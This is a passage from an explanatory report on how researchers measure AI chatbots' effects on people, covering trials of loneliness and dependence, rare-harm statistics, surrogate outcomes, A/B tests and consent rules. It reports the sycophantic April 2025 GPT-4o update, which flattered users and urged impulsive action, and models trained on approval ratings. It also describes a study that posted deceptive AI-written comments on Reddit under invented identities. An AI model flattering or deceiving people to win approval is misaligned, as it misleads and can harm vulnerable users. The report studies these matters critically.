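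The researchers also looked for signs of dependence in individuals. They classed 23% of participants as forming a dependency because these people felt sadder at parting over the month while liking the model less. The number needed to harm is how many people must be exposed for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure − share affected without)

It was 23 for warmer models compared with colder ones, which means a difference of about 4 percentage points. The P value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, so the evidence is only moderately strong. This dependency is a pattern in people's ratings, not a clinical diagnosis.

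A single-session experiment would have been misleading. People at first rated warmer models 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. In the study with only one conversation, warmth had no detectable effect on the desire for AI companionship a month later. Researchers therefore have to follow people for weeks to see attachment form, which limits how quickly they can test a new model.

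### Why the trials seem to disagree

The table shows the smallest effect each trial could detect with 80% power, using n ≈ 16/d² and assuming equal groups. Adjusting for people's initial scores would lower these figures.

| Trial | People | Comparison | Detectable effect (standard deviations) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | Replika or word games | 0.42 | No significant overall effect |
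| UBC | 296 | Chatbot, journal or fellow student | 0.40 | Chatbot no better than journal |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Versions of a chatbot | 0.22 | No significant effect |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Warmer or colder models | 0.14 | More attachment, no change in wellbeing |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | Personal AI conversations or life as usual | 0.05 | Lonelier and less satisfied |

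The results are compatible. Only Fréget and colleagues compared AI use with ordinary life, and they had enough participants to detect a small effect. Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots with each other, so a harm common to all the chatbots would not have appeared in their main comparisons.

Effects may also depend on the user. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a more favourable result, and Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked with a chatbot and loneliness fell. A fall over time is weak evidence on its own, but a chatbot may well do more good for people who have little human contact for it to replace.

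### Following users for a year

None of these trials kept people on their assigned activity for longer than four weeks. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months without assigning them to anything. In a simple version of this kind of analysis, with L for loneliness, U for chatbot use and the numbers 1 and 2 for successive surveys, researchers estimate

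L₂ = a + bU₁ + cL₁

U₂ = d + eL₁ + fU₁

If b is positive, people who used chatbots more went on to be lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. If e is positive, lonelier people went on to use chatbots more than their earlier use would predict.

The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. A single question may pick up short-lived feelings that a broad scale misses, or one of the results may be due to chance. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The French team reduced the risk of chance findings by naming its loneliness measures in advance and planning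 to correct for the number of tests.

Dunigan Folk, one of the survey's researchers, told 404 Media that the effects were small and similar in size in both directions. He advised against calling them a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be increasing both loneliness and chatbot use. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the main result but not the difference between the two measures.

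### Harms too rare for a trial

A trial in which nobody comes to severe harm may seem reassuring, but how reassuring it is depends on its size. If a harm strikes each person with probability p, the chance that none of n people suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is

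p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if none of 981 people had suffered a particular harm, the upper bound on its rate would be 3/981, or about 1 in 327. The trial could not exclude a harm that affects 1 person in 500, because a sample that size would contain no cases about one time in seven. Excluding a rate of 1 in 500 requires 1,500 people with no cases among them, and excluding 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000. Even at that lower rate, the harm would affect 10,000 of 100 million users.

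The rule assumes that researchers would notice every case. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 11% of participants, about 220 people, did not finish. A harm that affects 1 in 500 people would affect about four of the 2,028 participants on average, and all four could be among those who left. The French trial was much larger, but its questionnaires covered matters such as mood, loneliness and eating alone, so it can't count as a search for delusions. If researchers exclude people with a history of severe mental illness, the bound doesn't apply to the people who may be most at risk.

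Showing that a chatbot causes a rare harm takes many more people than ruling out such a harm, because some people would suffer it anyway. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has a psychotic episode during the study period without a chatbot, and 2 in 10,000 do with one. The average variance is about 0.00015 and the difference between the two rates is 0.0001, so the sample-size rule for success rates gives 16 × 0.00015/0.0001² = 240,000 people per arm.

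### Evidence on severe harm

It would be unethical for researchers to try to make severe harm more common by assigning people to a chatbot that they expect to make some of them delusional or suicidal, even if the participants consented. Researchers also have to step in when a participant shows signs of distress, so Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants continuously. Such monitoring may prevent the outcome the trial is meant to measure, so a trial with good safeguards can underestimate the risk to people who use a chatbot alone at home.

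A case report, in which a clinician describes one patient in detail, can show what the harm looked like, when it began and, if the patient shares the conversations, what the chatbot wrote. Such details can alert developers to a danger that nobody had thought to test for. Kirk and colleagues take reports of mental health crises among users as a sign that chatbots can do explicit harm to vulnerable people. But case reports can't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm or how many cases went unreported.

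They are also weak evidence that the chatbot was the cause. Suppose that 1 person in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year regardless of chatbots. Among 100 million users, that would be 20,000 people, many of whom will have talked to a chatbot shortly beforehand. The evidence is stronger if the delusion closely follows the chatbot's replies, or fades when the person stops using it, though the person may have recovered because of treatment that started at the same time.

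**Clinical records.** Health records cover enough people to include rare conditions, so researchers can start from existing cases instead of waiting for new ones. A case-control study compares chatbot use among people who have a condition with use among similar people who don't. About a third of participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. If a third of the comparison group had done so, their odds of use would be 0.5. Twice those odds would mean that half of the people with the condition had done so. Detecting that difference takes about 140 people in each group, compared with 240,000 per arm in the trial above.

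A case-control study is far more efficient than a randomized trial, but it loses the protection of random assignment. Someone developing psychosis may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot at night, so heavy use may be an early symptom rather than a cause. Medical records also show chatbot use only if the patient mentioned it and the clinician wrote it down, which becomes more likely once clinicians suspect a link. Asking patients and controls the same questions about their chatbot use in the period before the patients' first symptoms would reduce these problems but not eliminate them.

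**Scripted vulnerable users.** Researchers can also write messages in the voice of someone in crisis, such as a person who believes that strangers are sending them coded signals. They send the messages to a model, and clinicians judge whether its replies challenge the belief, encourage it or suggest getting help. The test puts nobody at risk, and researchers can repeat it thousands of times and on every new model. If a reply encourages self-harm, the developer has good reason to fix the model without waiting for proof that such replies injure people.

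A scripted test shows how the model behaves, not how it affects users. It can therefore detect what Akbulut and colleagues, writing about manipulation, call process harm, but not outcome harm. A perfect score also doesn't guarantee that the model behaves safely with real users. By the rule of three, 3,000 acceptable replies with no failures put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 for messages like those in the script. But a real person may write for weeks, change the subject or respond to the model's last message in ways that the script doesn't cover.

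The expected number of severe harms can be written as

N × v × b × h

where N is the number of users, v is the share who talk to the model while in crisis, b is the chance that it responds badly, and h is how much a bad response raises the chance of severe harm compared with a good one. Developers can estimate v from real conversations, and scripted tests give a rough estimate of b. With 100 million users, v = 0.1% and b = 5%, 5,000 people in crisis would receive a bad response. If h is 0.1%, five of them would come to severe harm because of it, and if h is 10%, 500 would. Scripts can't narrow that range, because h depends on what happens to real people after the conversation.

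## How long human studies take, and what automation can shorten

Researchers have to wait a year to find out whether a chatbot makes people lonelier over that time. Automation can't shorten the wait, but it can shorten much of the work before and after it. The total time saved depends on how much of the study's length that work takes up.

### The stages of a study

A human study usually has six stages: design, ethics review, recruitment, exposure (the period in which participants use the AI system or go without it), follow-up and analysis.

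In the design stage, AI can draft questionnaires, write the study's software and calculate sample sizes. It is less useful for finding out how hard a task will be for real people. Before the Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory, Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilots, but still overestimated how many novices would succeed. They suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or longer trials, both of which would add time.

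Using software to prepare an ethics application faster does not speed up the committee's review. The committee may also have to approve changes during a trial. On the second day of the Active Site trial, the researchers added an easier pass mark for the first task because so few people had met the original one.

Recruiting for a 15-minute online experiment is quick, but Active Site needed novices near Boston who were free for four hours every weekday for eight weeks. AI can write the advertisements and screen the applicants, but it can't increase the number of people with that much free time.

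Analysis is the easiest stage to speed up. Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find* describes a study in which a graduate student and a high-school student used language models to write code for predicting premature birth. The results matched those of expert teams and in one case beat them. But those datasets came with known outcomes, so the predictions were easy to check. A mistake in code that analyses a trial is harder to notice because nobody knows the true treatment effect. Publishing can require human judgment. An advisory board had to weigh the risks of publishing the Active Site results before authorising their release.

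Exposure and follow-up consist mostly of waiting, and recruiting more people doesn't shorten the wait. If a trial measures people after one week, a larger sample makes its estimate of the average effect at that point more precise, but doesn't show the effect after a year. In the study of expert persuaders, the AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, a decline that more participants on the first day would not have revealed.

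Effects can also grow. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, summarise a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. On social media, a change to how posts are ranked can take about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final level exponentially, then after a week it has reached

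1 − 2^(−7/30) ≈ 15%

of that level. Detecting it at that point takes about 45 times as many people as detecting the full effect. The researchers would also need to know the one-month figure to work out the final effect, and they can only learn that by waiting.

### How much faster a whole study can get

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. It applies equally well to a study:

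speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that can be accelerated, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a hypothetical study has 8 weeks of exposure and 52 weeks of other work, so that p = 52/60. If AI makes the other work ten times faster, it takes 5.2 weeks and the whole study takes 13.2 weeks instead of 60, a speed-up of 4.5. Even if the other work took no time, the 8 weeks of exposure would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed 60/8 = 7.5. If exposure lasts 52 weeks and the other work is unchanged, the same tenfold acceleration makes the study only 1.8 times faster, and the maximum speed-up is 2.

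A tenfold speedup of all the other work is an optimistic assumption, because that work includes ethics review and recruitment. The next table divides the same 60 weeks into stages, again with invented figures, and shows AI speeding up only design and analysis.

| Stage | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design and pilots | 20 | 2 |
| Ethics review | 8 | 8 |
| Recruitment | 10 | 10 |
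| Exposure | 8 | 8 |
| Analysis and writing | 14 | 1.4 |
| Total | 60 | 29.4 |

The study is now only about twice as fast. Ethics review and recruitment take 18 of the remaining 29 weeks, so a standing pool of volunteers or a pre-approved protocol would save more time than better software.

Running studies in parallel produces more results but doesn't make any single study finish sooner. A team that starts a year-long trial every month will eventually get a new result every month, but each result will be about an AI system that is at least a year old.

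### Research that needs only computation

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedical research with mathematics and the search for better computer programs. In mathematics and program search, a computer can often check a solution immediately and at almost no cost, so AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best. In biomedical research, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Safety questions about how people respond to AI are much closer to the biomedical case. If AI mainly speeds up work that computers can check, developers may produce new systems faster than anyone can measure their effects on people.

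However, work on AI capabilities also has to wait for users and hardware. According to Sigerson and colleagues, online platforms typically test a product change on users for three days to three months. Training a large model also occupies scarce chips for weeks or months, however fast the engineers write code. Suppose a capability project has 52 weeks of work that AI can speed up tenfold, 2 weeks of user testing and 12 weeks of training. AI would shorten it from 66 weeks to 19.2, making it 3.4 times faster, compared with 4.5 times for the study with eight weeks of exposure. Without the wait for training, the project would get 7.5 times faster.

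Some human studies, such as a persuasion experiment with a ten-minute conversation, might keep pace with product development. Falling behind is a much greater concern for studies of effects that take a year to appear, because those studies can't even double in speed. Developers can also work around their own slow experiments. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, so a slow one holds up few of the others, and a company can release a product and learn from its users afterwards. But a safety trial meant to inform a release has to finish before it.

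### How results expire before publication

According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, so even a trial that started the day training ended would produce results too late.

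The AI group gained access to two of the new models during the trial, GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. This made the trial more current, but its result reflects access to a changing set of models, mostly the older ones. The paper appeared in February 2026, about 34 weeks after the first session.

Later evidence suggests that part of the result is already out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations. The models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only reason the novices failed. The 2026 models give more accurate advice of this kind. That removes one of the reasons for the failure, but it doesn't show that novices would now succeed, because they would still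 have to do the work by hand.

Some results go out of date faster than others. A finding that a model gives no dangerous help may be out of date as soon as a better model appears, while a finding that it does will probably hold for more capable successors unless their safeguards improve. The control group's success rate should stay valid longer than either finding, since it doesn't depend on the model.

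METR considers the main constraint to be staff, especially people who are good at running operations, so more money alone would not solve the problem. The trial cost about as much as leading biology benchmarks, which METR puts at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Unlike a trial, a benchmark is cheap to rerun on the next model, but METR points out that models now beat most biology benchmarks within months. AI can take over some of the analysis, but much of the operational work is physical. For example, two coordinators had to carry every sample from the participants to the scorers so that the scorers would not learn who had used AI.

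Safeguards also take months to build. METR therefore advises developers to have them ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

### Regular and continuous trials

METR proposes running in-depth trials about every six months, each covering several models. Between trials, developers would keep testing each new model with benchmarks, and the trials would show whether benchmark scores still predicted what people could do. The plan assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after releasing it, which isn't possible once people have downloaded the model. METR accepts that the plan also fails if too much could go wrong between trials.

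If a trial began every six months and each took 34 weeks, as the 2025 trial did, each would begin before the previous one had been published. Faster analysis could fix this. A harder problem is that two trials a year give only two comparisons between benchmark scores and human performance, and each is imprecise. The 2025 results were compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI raising it more than two and a half times. It would take years to find out how closely benchmark scores track uplift.

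Regular trials are better suited to detecting large changes. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a repeat trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and the forecasters associated that result with twice the chance of a human-caused outbreak. By the sample-size rule for success rates, detecting that rise, from 6.6% to 33%, takes only about 33 people per arm, fewer than half as many as in 2025.

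A continuous trial, which METR mentions as a possibility for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, would recruit new participants as new models came out. The laboratory, staff and ethics approval would already be in place, which would remove most of the delay before exposure. But if 20 people started each month, reaching the 2025 trial's size would take nearly eight months, and developers would have released several more models by then. The researchers would so have to combine results across models and estimate a trend instead of a separate effect for each one. They would also have to keep recruiting controls, because search engines and beginners' skills change too. Comparing this year's AI group with last year's control group would mix those changes with the model's effect.

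METR says adding another model to a trial is straightforward once it has participants, since most of the costs are fixed. That is true if people can choose freely among the models, as they could in 2025, but then the trial can't show which model helped. Testing the models separately would take about 76 more people per model.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Researchers could avoid waiting a year for an outcome if something they can measure after a month predicts it. Such an early measure is called a surrogate endpoint. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

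A surrogate can fail even when it is closely linked to the outcome. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, hoping to prevent deaths. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* reports that the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats. But among the 1,498 patients, the risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs as with a placebo, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. The investigators stopped the trial early, after an average follow-up of ten months.

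The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a surrogate has to do. Let W be the treatment, S the early outcome, X the person's characteristics before the study and Y the long-term outcome. Prentice's condition is

P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

The early outcome has to reflect the treatment's entire effect on the long-term outcome. This means that once researchers know a person's early outcome and starting characteristics, knowing which group the person was in doesn't help them predict the long-term outcome.

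Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into a single prediction of the long-term one:

surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

Researchers estimate the relationship between early and late outcomes from older data that record both. They then use it to calculate the index for everyone in the new trial. The difference between the two groups' average index values is the estimated long-term effect. This method requires that Prentice's condition holds and that the relationship between early and late outcomes is the same in the older data as in the new trial.

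For a job-training programme in California, an index based on the first six quarters gave estimates close to the actual effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. The estimates are more precise because the index leaves out variation in the long-term outcome that the early outcomes don't predict.

An invented example shows how a new model can make the index inaccurate. In past data, loneliness after a year, on a 100-point scale, averages 50 − 4S, where S is the number of evenings a week people spend with others in week four. An older chatbot reduces S from 3 to 2.5, so the index predicts that loneliness will rise by 2 points, from 38 to 40. This prediction is right if the chatbot affects loneliness only by taking up evenings people would have spent with others.

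A new model encourages its users to go out, and S rises from 3 to 3.5, so the index predicts 2 points less loneliness. But the model also takes the user's side in every quarrel, which slowly damages friendships and adds 5 points by the end of the year. Loneliness actually rises by −2 + 5 = 3 points, so the index gets the direction wrong. The older data could not have revealed this, because the older chatbot didn't affect people in that way.

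Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks may predict purchases when ads are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people uninterested in the product. They recommend using several surrogates, such as clicks and time spent on the seller's website. In the loneliness example, researchers could ask about quarrels in week four, if they had thought of that danger. Athey and colleagues also prove that the assumptions cannot be tested if the treatment and the long-term outcome never appear in the same data.

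Other errors come from the older data. Sociable people go out more and may be less lonely for other reasons, so an extra evening out may not reduce loneliness by 4 points. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such confounding can make the index exaggerate long-term effects even when the whole effect passes through the early outcomes. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) shows that the index can also exaggerate when people in the older data received further treatments later, because the index counts the benefit of those treatments as an effect of the early outcomes.

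The record of these methods is mixed. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after only the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from the actual effect on 18-month revenue. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (2023), Bernard, Lee and Wang tested the method on nine long trials in development economics and found that it underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. That bias would matter little for a large effect, but the French trial of personal conversations with AI was designed to detect a difference of about 0.06, and a bias of 0.05 could hide most of a harm that small.

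Experience from online platforms is more encouraging. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Complete reversals seem rare but are more common when a change affects the quality of content. Facebook once weakened the filters against clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Use of a chatbot that flatters its users might follow the same pattern.

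People also keep using chatbots after the early measurement, and this later use can affect them in ways that S doesn't reflect. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* proposes a method for treatments that continue over time and tests it on two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat. Each experiment had more than a million users, far more than safety trials have.

Most workshop participants thought that an index works only for experiments like the ones it was built from, and that it goes out of date as products change. They concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even for checking a surrogate. Surrogates could therefore save a lot of time on small updates to a familiar chatbot, once a few long trials have shown that they work. They are least reliable for new kinds of models, where developers most need an early answer.

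### Losing the control group

All of these designs, except for the surrogate's older data, need people who go without the AI system. Such people are becoming harder to find, as METR discovered in its second experiment on software developers. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks, which were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, but an increasing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

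Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Holding back the tasks that AI would speed up most makes the estimate too low, even though the submitted tasks are randomly assigned. Suppose AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 tasks and by 60% on 40 others, an average of 30%. If developers hold back half of the second group, the average for the remaining 80 tasks is 22.5%. A larger experiment with the same selection would give a more precise estimate but would not remove the bias.

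Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of these tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the finished ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that METR could not repeat its study and published a survey in May 2026 instead. Saying METR could not repeat the study is an overstatement, since it did run the experiment. But surveys are a poor replacement, because the developers in METR's first study badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

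METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers don't choose. Both should reduce selection bias. Another option is to assign each developer to work with or without AI throughout. That would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but more of those who depend on AI would probably decline to take part, and the design has less statistical power. Shorter experiments can't measure effects that take months to develop.

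Other participants agree to go without AI and then use it anyway. Active Site could largely prevent this in its own laboratory with firewalls, but nobody can do that in people's homes for a year. In a pilot of the programming trial described earlier, 35% of the control group used AI. If everyone in the AI group uses it and the effect is the same for everyone, the measured difference shrinks to 65% of the true effect, and the trial needs about 2.4 times as many people (1/0.65²).

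Researchers can avoid much of this by comparing a new model with an older one, because few people will refuse to take part if they get an AI system either way. The difference between two models is likely to be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, so the trial needs more people, and the developer has to keep the older model running unchanged. This comparison also can't detect a harm that both models cause equally.

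## Experiments on live product users and studies with consent

Chatbot developers already run randomised experiments called A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on its existing users. This means developers have no trouble finding participants or a control group. Most of these users never learn that they took part.

Software assigns each account to version A or version B, usually by a calculation on the account number, so that returning users see the same version. The product then logs what people do, such as how many messages they send, whether they come back the next day and whether they click thumbs-up on a reply. Nobody has to recruit participants or collect questionnaires, so a first result can arrive within days. The control group keeps the current version, so the test can't show how using the chatbot compares with not using it.

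### Large samples and narrow outcomes

A trial with 490 people per arm can detect an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, while an A/B test with a million per arm can detect one of 0.004, using the rule n ≈ 16/d², where n is the number of people per arm and d is the effect in standard deviations. If about half of users return the next day, an effect of 0.004 standard deviations changes that share by 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, so a test on two million of them would involve one user in 600.

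Samples of this size would be large enough to detect even some rare harms. In the earlier example, detecting a doubling of psychotic episodes took 240,000 people per arm. The arms combined would be 0.04% of ChatGPT's weekly users. But a chatbot's logs don't record psychotic episodes or most of the other outcomes that safety researchers need.

| Question | What a product test typically records | What a safety study has to record |
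|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Ratings of replies | Beliefs before and after, or actions such as donations |
| Overreliance | Whether people keep an answer or ask again | Whether the answer they kept was wrong |
| Uplift | Requests answered or refused | Success at the task with and without AI |
| Psychological harm | Return visits and time spent | Loneliness, dependence, contact with other people |

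Return visits are especially ambiguous. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, quote OpenAI's spokesperson saying that the company tracks whether people come back because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. But people also come back because they have become dependent on a product. A larger sample measures the change in return visits more precisely, but doesn't show whether usefulness or dependence explains it.

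### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later the company began withdrawing the update. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

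The update had done well on most of the company's checks. Offline evaluations, which test a model without users, generally looked good. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to return daily.

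Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that the team had found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. But none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and the safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

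OpenAI thinks the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings, and a model trained to win approval will tend to get high ratings whether or not its answers are good. Testing the update on more people would have left this bias in place and made the wrong decision look better supported.

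*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That is true but incomplete, because users began complaining about the flattery as soon as the update came out. At least part of the problem was therefore visible in the short term to anyone who looked for it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI withdrew the update and went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. Case reports like these can't show how much the flattery contributed.

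Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, and give testers' impressions more weight even when A/B results look good. It also promised better A/B tests but didn't say which outcomes it would add. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, so return visits remained a target even though the episode had shown their limits as a measure.

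Software can test for sycophancy without human participants by checking whether a model praises a bad idea, and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The launch failed for lack of a simple test like this, not for lack of a human trial. How much the flattery changed people's decisions or wellbeing is a question about human response. The release left no good way to answer it, because OpenAI sent the update to everyone within two days and measured neither outcome.

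### What developers publish from real conversations

Developers can also learn from conversations without changing the product. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, so that no person had to read them. Five broad classifiers checked for signs such as loneliness or dependence. Twenty narrower classifiers, such as one for pet names, ran only if a related broad one had found something. This saves a lot of computing, but the narrow classifiers don't run on conversations where the broad ones missed something.

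The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. Most of the power users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this group almost completely.

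The same paper shows how someone with only the logs might mistakenly conclude that voice causes emotional cues. On the platform, most of these cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the accompanying 981-person trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users did not clearly show more of them. Phang and colleagues conclude that people looking for an emotional exchange tend to choose voice.

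In ChatGPT, 4,076 people answered a pop-up survey. Those who called the chatbot a friend also triggered more of the classifiers, which suggests that the classifiers measure something real. But this comparison included only the roughly 400 respondents who had written mostly in English, and people who answer pop-up surveys may not be typical.

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users were in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These are signs in text, not diagnoses, and the estimates don't show whether ChatGPT caused them.

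Rates this low are also very sensitive to classifier mistakes. Suppose 700 users in a million show such signs and the classifier finds them all, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,700 people, almost 60% of them wrongly. Comparing two versions of a chatbot is safer than relying on either rate alone, because if the number of false alarms is the same for both, it cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

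Anthropic has published similar analyses of Claude. In 2025 it classified 2.9% of conversations as emotional, meaning that people came for support, personal advice or company. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated conversations higher when they had more potential for this kind of harm, which is a further reason to distrust approval as a measure of safety.

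Outsiders can check only part of this work. OpenAI released the classifiers' instructions, so anyone can run the classifiers on other conversations and see how often they disagree with human readers. But outsiders can't rerun them on the original 3 million conversations, confirm how the company drew the sample, or find out which analyses it chose not to publish. Phang and colleagues validated each classifier only on a small set of internal examples.

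### Whom the consent rules cover

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, covers studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. These studies generally need participants' informed consent and approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. A company that tests its own chatbot with its own money usually falls outside both sets of rules. The Common Rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a company can argue that a test to choose between two versions of a product does not meet that definition.

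Under the Common Rule, a review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study couldn't practicably be done otherwise, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Even when participants consent, the board still has to judge whether the risks are reasonable. OpenAI and MIT obtained a review board's approval for their joint trial, but a developer has no general duty to seek such approval for an A/B test.

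The best-known dispute over these limits began in 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For a week in January 2012, Facebook showed some of 689,003 users fewer positive posts from their friends, and others fewer negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts, a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. With roughly 155,000 people in each condition, the experiment was large enough to detect an effect half that size.

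The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Two of the researchers were linked to Cornell University, whose review board decided it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern. The journal noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but said the study may not have respected the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out.

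The experiment couldn't show that nobody was harmed, though some people took its tiny effect as proof of that. The effect was an average, so some users could have been affected more than others. The researchers also didn't ask anyone how they felt. They counted words, which Facebook could log automatically, but a person can write fewer cheerful words without being sadder.

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers first used a model to infer the other person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's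 rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the researchers agreed not to publish it.

In a draft, the researchers claimed that the AI comments were several times as persuasive as those of ordinary members. Secrecy avoided one weakness of other persuasion experiments, whose participants know they are being studied. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to human or AI comments, so their comparison is weaker than those in the large experiments that later tested AI against human persuaders with participants' consent. The researchers deceived people on the forum to get a result that they could largely have obtained from consenting volunteers.

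### Access to company data

European law may soon let outside researchers see what developers have measured. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks". These include serious harm to mental wellbeing, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). The duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated.

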